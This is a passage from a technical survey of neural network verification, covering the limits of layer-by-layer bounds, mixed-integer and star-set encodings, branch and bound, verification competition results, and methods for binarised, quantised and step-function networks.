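Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the loss to the same cause in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They show that if a layer's inputs could take every combination of values in their intervals, the best slopes in α-CROWN would give an exact lower bound for that layer. The bound is loose because the intervals allow combinations that no image produces. Their verifier therefore keeps the shape that the weights give the previous layer's region, instead of enclosing it in intervals again.

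Chiu and colleagues tested their method on Euclidean balls, which limit the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. Intervals are especially loose here, because the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for an MNIST image. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) had already used the ball's shape to tighten linear bounds by up to a factor of √n, but it worked well mainly on networks trained so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes. On five other MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Chiu and colleagues raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 per cent over earlier methods. They say their method extends to boxes, though the gain there should be smaller.

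Joint bounds have a limit of their own. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer that computes

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 on this box. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0, although no input produces that pair. So a verifier that works layer by layer can't prove a lower bound above 0, even if it computes the tightest convex bounds on all neurons of a layer together. Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that the verifier remains incomplete when it treats any fixed number of layers jointly or when the activation is sigmoid or tanh.

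Cutting the input box tightens the bound because each part has its own, smaller convex region. In this example, a single cut at x₂ = 0 raises the best layer-by-layer bound from 0 to 2/3 in both halves. If the rival class had a constant score of 0.5, the cut would change the result from "unknown" to "proved".

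## When can splitting into cases give an exact answer?

Splitting a box into parts tightens the bounds for any network, but for a ReLU network the right splits make them exact. Although kinks cause problems for derivative-based solvers, a verifier can split the box along the kink of every unstable neuron. The network is then affine in each part, so linear programming can find the lowest margin there.

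In the small network with classes A and B, let t = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 again. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the margin is t − 0.1 where t ≥ 0 and −t − 0.1 where t ≤ 0. Its lowest value in both cases is −0.1, at t = 0. The derivative is undefined there, but linear programming doesn't require it, and the minimum in each case lies on the edge of that case's region.

With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ cases, but many combinations may be impossible. For example, the two neurons of the small network can never both be positive. With two inputs, the kink of each ReLU in the first layer is a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. A single hidden layer of 40 neurons therefore has at most 821 cases instead of 1.1 trillion. With 40 or more inputs, all 2⁴⁰ combinations can occur, so exact methods are much easier to use on a table with two columns than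 on an image. Further layers add more cases for both.

### One binary variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives each unstable ReLU one binary variable a, which is 1 on the positive piece and 0 on the negative one. Stable neurons need none. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l = −2 and u = 3, and its output is y. The standard conditions are:

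- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ 3a
- y ≤ x + 2(1 − a)

In general, the last two conditions are y ≤ ua and y ≤ x − l(1 − a). If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y equals x. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y is 0 and x can't be positive. The encoding is exact and contains no square root or product of variables. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) uses binary variables like a to prove properties of networks for power systems.

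A solver begins by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. As *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes, this leaves a linear program, which is easier to solve. Eliminating a from the last two conditions gives y ≤ 0.6x + 1.2, the upper line of the triangle from the previous section. At x = 0, the fractional value a = 0.4 lets y reach 1.2, although the true output is 0. To remove this error, the solver makes two copies of the problem, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1.

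The limits l and u strongly affect how many copies the solver needs. With limits as loose as l = −200 and u = 300, the relaxed problem would allow y to reach 120 at x = 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore uses its linear bounds to compute tight intervals before it builds a mixed-integer program, which it does only for smaller networks.

Max pooling needs one binary variable aᵢ for each input xᵢ. For y = max(x₁, …, xₖ), the conditions are y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − aᵢ) for every input, and a₁ + … + aₖ = 1. The input with aᵢ = 1 must equal the maximum, and each constant Mᵢ must be large enough that the upper limits from the other inputs don't restrict y. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) sets Mᵢ to the largest upper bound in the window minus the lower bound of xᵢ. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* instead subtracts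 that lower bound from the largest upper bound among the other inputs, which can make Mᵢ smaller.

For example, let a window contain values with these ranges:

- x₁ from 2 to 5
- x₂ from 3 to 4
- x₃ from 0 to 2.5
- x₄ from 0 to 3

The maximum is at least 3, so x₃ and x₄ can't exceed it and the encoding can drop them. The remaining upper limits are y ≤ x₁ + 2(1 − a₁) and y ≤ x₂ + 2(1 − a₂). The looser rule would use 3 instead of 2 as the coefficient in the first limit. Average pooling is linear and needs no binary variables, as *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) points out.

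An exact encoding can still have a loose relaxation. For the maximum of two values between 0 and 1, letting the binary variables take fractional values gives the same upper bound as the triangle relaxation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derived strictly tighter encodings for ReLU and max pooling, which substantially shortened solving times on image classifiers.

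Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to avoid most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the correct value for its input. It fixes these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only if it has to keep fixing it. Its successor, Marabou (2019), also handles other piecewise-linear functions, including max pooling. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, uses a technique from logic solvers to record each combination of pieces that it finds has no solution and skip every later case that contains it.

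Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 contest solved all 186 problems on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Carrying exact sets through the layers

Methods based on star sets reach the same exact answer by tracking the whole set of possible values forwards through the network. A star set consists of a centre, fixed directions and a multiplier for each direction, with linear constraints on the multipliers. In an ImageStar, the centre and directions are images, so a convolution can act on them directly.

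In the 3×3 example from the section on intervals, suppose only the centre pixel varies, between 0.8 and 1.0. The ImageStar is the original image plus a times an image that is 1 at the centre pixel and 0 elsewhere, with a between −0.1 and 0.1. Applying the convolution to both images gives the four outputs:

- top left: 1.2 + a
- top right: −0.1
- bottom left: −0.5 − a
- bottom right: 1.3 + a

ReLU replaces the top-right and bottom-left values with 0. The bottom-right value always exceeds the top-left one by 0.1, so max pooling returns exactly 1.3 + a and no split is needed. We could not tell which value is larger from their intervals alone, because the top-left interval, 1.1 to 1.3, overlaps the bottom-right one, 1.2 to 1.4.

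If all nine pixels vary by 0.1, the top-right neuron's input ranges from −0.4 to 0.2. The exact method then splits the star into two copies. One adds the condition that this input is at least 0 and keeps the value, while the other adds the opposite condition and sets the value to 0. Max pooling also splits a star if more than one value in the window could be the largest, but average pooling and convolution never do.

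Together, the final stars contain exactly the outputs that the network can produce. The star-set tool NNV can use them to construct every counterexample in the box, whereas a search usually stops after finding one. However, the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron, so NNV and another tool, nnenum, also use approximate sets. NNV tries progressively tighter approximations and computes the exact set only when these fail to prove the specification.

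### Branch and bound

Most cases don't need an exact answer, since any positive lower bound on the margin proves the specification. Branch and bound, which E-Globe also uses, therefore splits only the cases its bounds leave undecided. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for ReLU networks, in which the search ends when no case remains or when a case with every ReLU fixed still has a negative margin.

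The bound for a case must use the condition that defines it. In the small network, h₁ + h₂ equals t in the case t ≥ 0. But t can be as low as −1.2 in the box, so a verifier that ignored the condition would get a lower bound of −1.2, although the true minimum for the case is 0. β-CROWN subtracts βt for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the value where t ≥ 0, so the minimum of t − βt over the whole box is a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1, this bound is 0, the exact minimum. β-CROWN tunes β by gradient steps, as α-CROWN tunes its slopes, so it can bound many cases at once on a GPU without calling a linear-programming solver.

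On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases. That is far fewer than the number of possible combinations, because one good bound can settle a case that contains billions of them. The bound rose or stayed the same in 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the steps from a case to one of its halves. It fell in the rest because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for each case, and these can be worse than the old ones.

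If bounds nearly always rise along a branch, a verifier does not need to compute every bound. Ren and colleagues' method fixes several ReLUs at once, in jumps of increasing length, until the bound becomes positive, then searches backwards for the point where the sign changed. On 500 problems, this method and a variant that predicts that point cut average running time by 17 to 30 per cent.

### Splitting a smooth curve

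*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends the method to functions without straight pieces. Its framework, GenBaB, first computes linear bounds for the whole problem. If they fail, it splits the input intervals of selected nonlinear functions and computes new bounds for each part. It also handles operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in a transformer.

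The natural split point for a ReLU is 0, but for a curved activation the best point depends on the interval. For tanh between 0 and 1, the closest parallel lines that bound the curve, one of which passes through its end points, are 0.082 apart. Splitting the interval at 0.5 reduces the larger of the two parts' gaps to 0.023, but splitting at 0.55 reduces it to 0.019, because the curve bends more sharply in the right half. Finding the best point for every neuron in every case would be slow, so GenBaB works out good split points in advance and looks them up during the search. To choose which neuron to split, it uses the linear bounds to estimate how much each split would raise the margin.

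With one, two, four and eight equal pieces, the largest gap for this curve is about 0.082, 0.023, 0.006 and 0.0015. Cutting each piece in half divides the gap by about four, but no finite number of cuts removes it, because no part of the curve is straight. A ReLU's gap disappears after one cut. If a smooth network's lowest margin is above zero, enough cuts can still prove the specification in exact arithmetic. The number of cuts grows as that margin approaches zero, and if the margin is exactly zero, the search may never end.

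GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, so that tool's contest results on two benchmarks indicate how well GenBaB works. One benchmark contains two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In each of its 200 problems, every pixel can change by up to 1/255. The proposers removed images that were easy to verify with simple linear bounds and images on which a strong attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining problems in 2025 and 123 in 2026. The other benchmark concerns power grids and uses sigmoid, squares, sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN solved 63 of its 69 problems in 2025 and 68 in 2026.

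### What the contests measured

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 contest. Ladner and colleagues observe that the best ones combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, as in the year before. The table shows the share of problems that α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, solved on the main image benchmarks. It also shows the 2026 results of the tools in second and third place. The 2025 figures are from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Metaroom contains indoor pictures under tiny camera movements, and YOLO is a simplified object detector. A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to that group's output.

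| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Layers | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | Vibecheck 2026 | PyRAT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | fully connected, ReLU | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Metaroom | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | convolution, ReLU | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | convolution, residual, ReLU, batch normalisation | 64.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
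| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | as for CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | convolution, ReLU, max pooling | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | convolution, residual, softmax, batch normalisation | 62.5% | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| YOLO | 8,112 | not clear | convolution, residual, ReLU, sigmoid | 84.7% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
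| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 905,000 to 1.8 million | convolution, sign, max pooling, batch normalisation | 95.6% | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |

"Solved" includes counterexamples, which can be much easier to find than proofs. On CORA in 2026, α,β-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and only 25 proofs. On the traffic signs, whose networks use sign activations, no tool proved anything in either year. The VGG16 result is more impressive, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications in 2026 on a network with max pooling, though some of those specifications let only one pixel change. Small differences between the years mean little, because the random selection of images can change.

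An entry called SuperSimple helps to separate the contribution of splitting from that of linear bounds. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops there. It uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN. These are the numbers of specifications each tool proved in 2026:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple, no splitting | α,β-CROWN, with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
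| Power grids | 17 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference on the harder problems, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, α,β-CROWN has other refinements, and the last two benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could prove.

A new benchmark of six image classifiers shows where splitting runs out of time. The classifiers were trained with MTL-IBP, one of the methods that keep interval bounds narrow. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, it certified 66.0 per cent of images for the standard network and left 6.6 per cent undecided. A wider version classified more images correctly, 85.4 against 83.5 per cent, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 per cent, with 14.3 per cent undecided. The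 wider network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier may be too slow to prove it. The contest used 60 problems of varied difficulty drawn from all six networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

### Unsupported layers and doubtful proofs

Several tools accept only some kinds of layer. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. nnenum is built for ReLU networks and gained partial support for residual connections only in 2026. Agate can't handle operations whose output shape depends on the input. α,β-CROWN covers max pooling, sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, and PyRAT covers sigmoid, softmax and rounding down. In 2026, six tools solved at least one vision-transformer problem, four solved at least one VGG16 problem, and three solved at least one traffic-sign problem. The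 other tools may have lacked support for a layer, run out of time or not entered.

A tool that uses a complete method can still be unsound. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so they contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV lost no points when the contest organisers checked counterexamples exactly, but received 19 penalties when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Besides star sets, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, but the contest report doesn't specify whether that method produced these answers.

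In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result is doubtful, because it solved only 24.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 problems. The transformer benchmark also contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a tool would rarely lose points for a false proof there.

SAT-ReLU is a better check because its proposer knows the answers in advance. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors in the regular part of the contest were on this benchmark. Tsao and Talbot had already obtained false proofs on it from α,β-CROWN after switching off that tool's attacks. SuperSimple's errors may have the same cause, since its attack found only 34 of the 50 counterexamples, leaving the rest to the linear bounds. The cause isn't certain, because the contest also counts a missing counterexample as an error.

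Among the leading tools, α,β-CROWN made one error in the regular part of the 2026 contest, and Vibecheck and PyRAT made none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

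## How are networks with thresholds and rounding bounded?

Splitting a ReLU network into cases gives exact answers because the network is affine in each case. The sign function is constant in each case but jumps between them, so no continuous formula can reproduce it. Functions with jumps occur in binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, in quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits, and in the rules that select an object detector's final results.

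Binarised networks need little memory and run fast on phones and embedded devices. Exact methods for verifying them have existed since 2017, but the contest tools proved no properties of the traffic-sign networks.

### Training through a jump

Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss. The slope of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the weights would never change. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, computes the network's output with the sign function but treats that function as the identity when calculating the slope. Training also keeps a real-valued version of each weight, and the network uses only its sign. Small adjustments can then add up until the sign flips.

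Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found that the substitute slope used in training affects robustness. A common choice is 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255, a network trained this way resisted an adversarial attack on 22.8 per cent of the images, but exact verification showed that it was robust on only 11.1 per cent. The attack uses the same substitute slope, which had apparently become a poor guide to finding adversarial images. Jia and Rinard then used the slope 1 − tanh²(αx) and reset α in each training round to make the attack as strong as possible. The resulting network resisted the attack on 24.7 per cent of the images and was verified as robust on 20.1 per cent. Also training on counterexamples from the verifier raised the verified figure to 22.6 per cent.

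### Intervals and lines at a jump

Let sign(x) be 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. This function never decreases, so the endpoint rule for ReLU is exact here too. An interval on one side of zero gives a constant, but one that crosses zero gives the interval from −1 to 1, even if the input ranges only from −0.001 to 0.001.

A few such crossings are enough to leave nearly every neuron in the next layer undecided. For example, if a neuron has 576 inputs with weights of 1 or −1, and 58 of the inputs, about a tenth, are undecided, IBP gives its weighted sum an interval that extends 58 either side of the centre. If the signs of the other 518 terms are random, the centre is typically about 23 from zero, so the interval contains zero, and the neuron is undecided, in roughly 99 per cent of cases.

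Rounding loosens the bounds less if its steps are small. Rounding a value x with step size s moves it by at most s/2, so the result lies between x − s/2 and x + s/2. These bounds are already linear in x, so terms in x can still cancel in later layers.

For sign on an interval from l below zero to u above it, the graph consists of a flat piece at −1 and a flat piece at 1. The smallest convex region that contains both is a trapezoid with these four sides:

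- y ≥ −1
- y ≤ 1
- y ≤ 1 − 2x/l
- y ≥ −1 + 2x/u

The third line passes through (l, −1) and (0, 1), and the fourth through (0, −1) and (u, 1). *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives the general version for a step between any two values at any threshold.

A verifier that substitutes backwards needs one upper and one lower line for sign(x). Any line through (0, 1) with a slope between 0 and −2/l, where l is the lower bound on x, is a valid upper bound, so the verifier can tune the slope like α for ReLU. For example, if a later neuron computes sign(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, IBP gives −2 to 2. With slope 1, the bounds on sign(x) are x − 1 and x + 1, which give −1 to 1, the tightest possible range.

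Unlike the ReLU triangle, the trapezoid doesn't get tighter at x = 0 as the input interval shrinks, as long as the interval contains zero. When the interval narrows from [−1, 1] to [−0.01, 0.01], the triangle's height at x = 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.005, while the trapezoid's stays at 2.

### One binary variable and the value zero

A mixed-integer program can represent the sign function with one binary variable a:

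- y = 2a − 1
- x ≤ ua
- x ≥ l(1 − a)

If a = 1, then y = 1 and x lies between 0 and u. If a = 0, then y = −1 and x lies between l and 0. Letting a take fractional values gives exactly the trapezoid.

At x = 0 the encoding allows both outputs, because these programs can't express the strict condition x < 0. This is sound, but it can produce a false counterexample, which running the real network will expose. Replacing x ≤ ua with a condition that forces x ≤ −0.001 when a = 0 would remove the ambiguity, but it would also exclude every input that puts x between −0.001 and 0. The verifier would miss any counterexample there and could report a false proof.

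Sums in a binarised network can be exactly zero. For example, 576 random terms of 1 or −1 add up to zero about 3 per cent of the time. Some software returns 0 for sign(0), so the encoding has to follow the deployed network's convention.

### Binarised networks as logic puzzles

The ambiguity disappears if the sums are whole numbers. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this to turn a network into a purely logical formula. In one example, a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 from inputs of 1 or −1. Batch normalisation then adds 0.1, multiplies by 0.06 and adds another 0.1. The result is non-negative when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27. Since x₁ − x₂ is a whole number, this is equivalent to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1, which fails only if x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. The neuron therefore computes "x₁ is 1 or x₂ is −1", a formula with no decimals.

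In general, each neuron checks whether at least D of n statements are true. Max pooling followed by the sign function is a logical "or" if the scale between them is positive, because the result is 1 when at least one value in the window passes the threshold.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for an allowed image that the network misclassifies. If it proves that none exists, the specification holds. An ordinary SAT solver accepts only "or" statements, so Narodytska and colleagues add helper variables that record whether at least j of the first i statements are true. A neuron with 576 inputs and a threshold of 288 needs about 166,000 helper variables.

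They also split the search after the first block of layers. Once every sign in that block is known, the class is fully determined. The solver uses one formula to find a pattern of signs that some allowed image produces, and a second to check whether that pattern leads to a wrong class. If it doesn't, the solver finds the reason and excludes every other pattern to which the same reason applies.

On 200 MNIST images, the plain SAT version settled 180 to 191 cases, depending on how much the pixels could change, and an integer-programming version settled 130 to 165. The split search settled slightly fewer than plain SAT on ordinary digits but more on rotated ones. The number of images proved robust fell from 138 for changes of one brightness step to 3 for changes of five, so nearly all the cases settled at five steps had counterexamples.

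### Training for the solver

Jia and Rinard made this approach much faster with a solver that handles "at least D of n" directly by counting, without helper variables. For example, if a neuron needs at least three of five statements to be true, its output is 1 as soon as three are true. If its output must be 1 and two statements are false, the other three must be true.

They also made rounding the first step of the network and, for adversarial training, set the rounding interval to twice the allowed pixel change. Each pixel in the box then rounds to at most two possible values, apart from ties. The proof still covers every real-valued image in the box, because the deployed network rounds its input too.

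The largest gains came from training networks that are easy to verify. An earlier technique set small weights to zero, but mainly in the fully connected layers, leaving the convolutions dense. Jia and Rinard gave each weight a separate, trainable on-off switch, which spread the zeros more evenly. For a small MNIST network, the total share of zeros rose only from 81 to 84 per cent, but the average solving time fell from 756 to 0.002 seconds. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. A larger network also needed a penalty on high thresholds D, which cut the average solving time from 2,443 to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9 to 96.3 per cent.

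They compared their larger binarised networks with published results for ReLU networks of the same architecture. The accuracies are ordinary, then certified, in per cent:

| Images and pixel change | Binarised | Time per image | ReLU | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±0.1 | 97.5 / 91.7 | 0.11 s | 99.0 / 95.6 | 157 s |
| MNIST, ±0.3 | 96.4 / 77.6 | 0.12 s | 97.5 / 59.6 | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±2/255 | 47.4 / 30.5 | 0.18 s | 61.4 / 41.4 | 366 s |
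| CIFAR-10, ±8/255 | 35.0 / 22.6 | 0.18 s | 42.8 / 19.8 | 422 s |

The solver never reached the 120-second limit on the binarised networks, so it found a counterexample for every correctly classified image that it did not certify. The results can therefore also be used to test attacks. For the smaller binarised network at ±0.3 on MNIST, 80.7 per cent of the images survived the attack, but only 66.4 per cent were robust.

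Verification of the ReLU networks timed out on up to 24 per cent of the images, which explains part of the binarised networks' advantage at ±0.3. The comparison is also old, and on CIFAR-10 at ±2/255, AD-CERT's ReLU networks have more than twice the certified accuracy of the binarised ones. The binarised networks are very quick to verify but classify colour images poorly.

*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) addresses networks that mix binarised and ordinary layers, which a purely logical formula can't represent. It uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. The solver extends Reluplex and treats each sign function as two linear cases.

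### Proofs that another program can check

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that records each step of its proof. A separate, formally verified program then checks the steps, which protects users from errors in the solver. During development, these checks exposed a bug in how the solver tracked its counts that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

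The benchmark has 960 problems, in which an attacker may flip a limited number of input bits. No counterexample exists for 125 of them. The new solver proved all 125 within 500 seconds each, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. The best alternative toolchain confirmed 77.

Since most of the problems have counterexamples, Yang and colleagues also estimate how many each problem has. Their program adds random conditions that each remove about half of the remaining counterexamples, until few enough remain to list. If n remain after m conditions, the estimate is n · 2ᵐ. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The program produced checked estimates for 86 per cent of the problems, compared with 4 per cent for the previous method. Such counts distinguish a network with one rare failure from one that fails often.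 However, the benchmark's binary inputs are simpler than photographs with 256 brightness levels.

### Star sets with steps

Star sets can also handle jumps. Antal and colleagues extended them in 2023 to leaky ReLU, hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step. For an exact result, the verifier splits the star at the threshold and sets the neuron's value to the lower level in one part and the upper level in the other. For a faster, approximate result, it keeps one star and adds the four sides of a trapezoid enclosing the step as constraints.

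*Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) covers every function made of finitely many straight pieces, with or without jumps. Its approximate method collects the end points of all the pieces within the neuron's interval and takes the smallest convex region around them, which is the tightest possible for a single neuron. Describing this region takes at most 2n conditions for n pieces, so a function that rounds to four levels needs at most eight.

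One test network controls a thermostat. It has two inputs, the temperature and whether the heater is on, and 20 hidden ReLU neurons. A unit step turns its output into "on" or "off". The exact method took 32 milliseconds to show that the network can leave the heater on between 22 and 23 degrees, where it should switch off. It also proved that the network always turns the heater on at or below 17 degrees, with no lower limit on the temperature.

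Another network, with 60 inputs, classifies sonar readings. The exact method proved the network robust to input changes of 0.01 for two of four readings, and the approximate method did so for one. One exact calculation took 206 seconds.

Neither network is a hard test of step functions, because the unit step comes after the last neuron. One could skip the step and check whether that neuron's value stays on the correct side of the threshold. None of the four benchmarks contains images or hidden layers of step functions, which would need far more splits.

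### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores weights and activations as small whole numbers, often eight bits long, and rounds after each layer. In an integer program, a whole-number variable y with x − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ x + 0.5 represents rounding. At x = 2.5 this allows both 2 and 3, so ties need the same care as zero does in the sign function. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses integer programming.

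Another approach describes the network with bit vectors, the fixed-length strings of bits that hardware processes, and gives the result to an SMT solver. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) presents three techniques that made this approach several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools on robustness problems. It also proves that verification is PSPACE-hard when the specification itself uses bit vectors. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. When the specification is only a box and a margin, running the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, so the search for one stays in NP, and the extra difficulty must come from the specification language. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) continues this work with a bit-vector logic whose satisfiability problem is only NP-complete.

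*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) verifies the program that runs the network, including its limited precision. It replaces smooth activations with discretised versions and uses interval analysis to narrow the search, which speeds up verification by orders of magnitude. With few bits, an activation has few possible inputs, so a complete table can replace its formula exactly, and even tanh needs no closed form.

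### Why a quantised copy needs its own proof

Engineers often train a network with real-valued weights and round them before deployment, but a proof about the original network may not hold for the rounded one. Suppose the specification requires the margin 0.30x₁ − 0.26x₂ to be positive when both inputs are between 0.9 and 1. The minimum is 0.01, so the specification is true. Rounding the weights to one decimal gives 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂, whose minimum is −0.03, so the specification becomes false. Rounding can also make a false specification true. With weights 0.26 and −0.24 the minimum is −0.006, but rounding them to 0.3 and −0.2 raises it to 0.07. According to *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), Giacobbe and colleagues showed that results for quantised networks can differ greatly from those for real-valued and floating-point versions.

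As with a smoothed network, a proof carries over if the minimum margin exceeds 2τ, where no score differs by more than τ between the two networks anywhere in the box. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* to transfer proofs from a pruned network to the original. For a quantised copy, τ must cover the rounding of both weights and activations across the whole box, not just on test images.

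### Enclosing smooth curves between steps

Li and colleagues also use step functions to verify networks that have no jumps. They cut a neuron's input interval into segments and replace the activation with two step functions, one set to the activation's lowest value in each segment and the other to its highest, so the real curve always lies between them. A discrete solver then only has to choose a segment for each neuron. With 64 segments, each choice takes six binary variables if the solver numbers the segments in binary, or 64 if it uses one variable per segment.

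Most of the team work for a quantum-technology company, and they target the Ising machine, specialized hardware that searches for the best combination of many yes-or-no variables.

Steps follow a curve less closely than straight lines do. For tanh between 0 and 1, these are the largest gaps between the upper and lower bounds:

| Equal segments | Gap between steps | Gap between lines |
|---|---|---|
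| 1 | 0.762 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.124 | 0.0015 |

Doubling the number of segments only roughly halves the gap between steps.

Swish falls before it rises, so Li and colleagues write functions like it as the difference of two functions that never decrease. For Swish, the second function can be the total amount the curve has fallen so far, which rises from 0 to 0.28 and then stays constant. Splitting each function this way doubles the number of activation variables.

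The method provably reaches a verdict whenever the smallest margin is not exactly zero and the segments are narrow enough. With three layers, slopes of at most 1 and absolute weights that add up to 5 at each neuron, this guarantee requires segments narrower than about 0.0005 for a margin of 0.06, so an input interval of width 2 would need over 4,000 segments. Far fewer were enough in a test on 100 MNIST images and a sigmoid network with layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons, where the share of definite verdicts approached 100 per cent as the number of segments rose from 2 to 64.

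The Ising machine did not yet bring an advantage. On a small Iris network, it took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, while an ordinary mixed-integer solver took 0.3 to 1.2. Its verdicts matched the exact ones for ReLU but differed for one flower with sigmoid. Its search is heuristic, so if it finds no counterexample, one may still exist, as with a local solver.

Another result depends strongly on the number of inputs. When a combination of pieces is impossible, the solver looks for a few neurons in one layer that already conflict, given the choices in earlier layers. It can then exclude every combination that contains the same conflict. With n inputs, at most n + 1 neurons are needed to show the conflict. On the four-column banknote data, where the limit is five neurons, excluding these combinations cut the average time from 20.6 to 1.4 seconds at the largest input change. For 784 pixels, the limit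 is 785 neurons, more than many layers contain.

### Choosing among detections

An object detector proposes many rectangles, each with a confidence score, and discards those below a threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which goes through the remaining rectangles from the highest score down and removes any that overlaps one already kept by more than a set limit. Both steps make the output discontinuous, and the layers in the contest's YOLO benchmark include neither.

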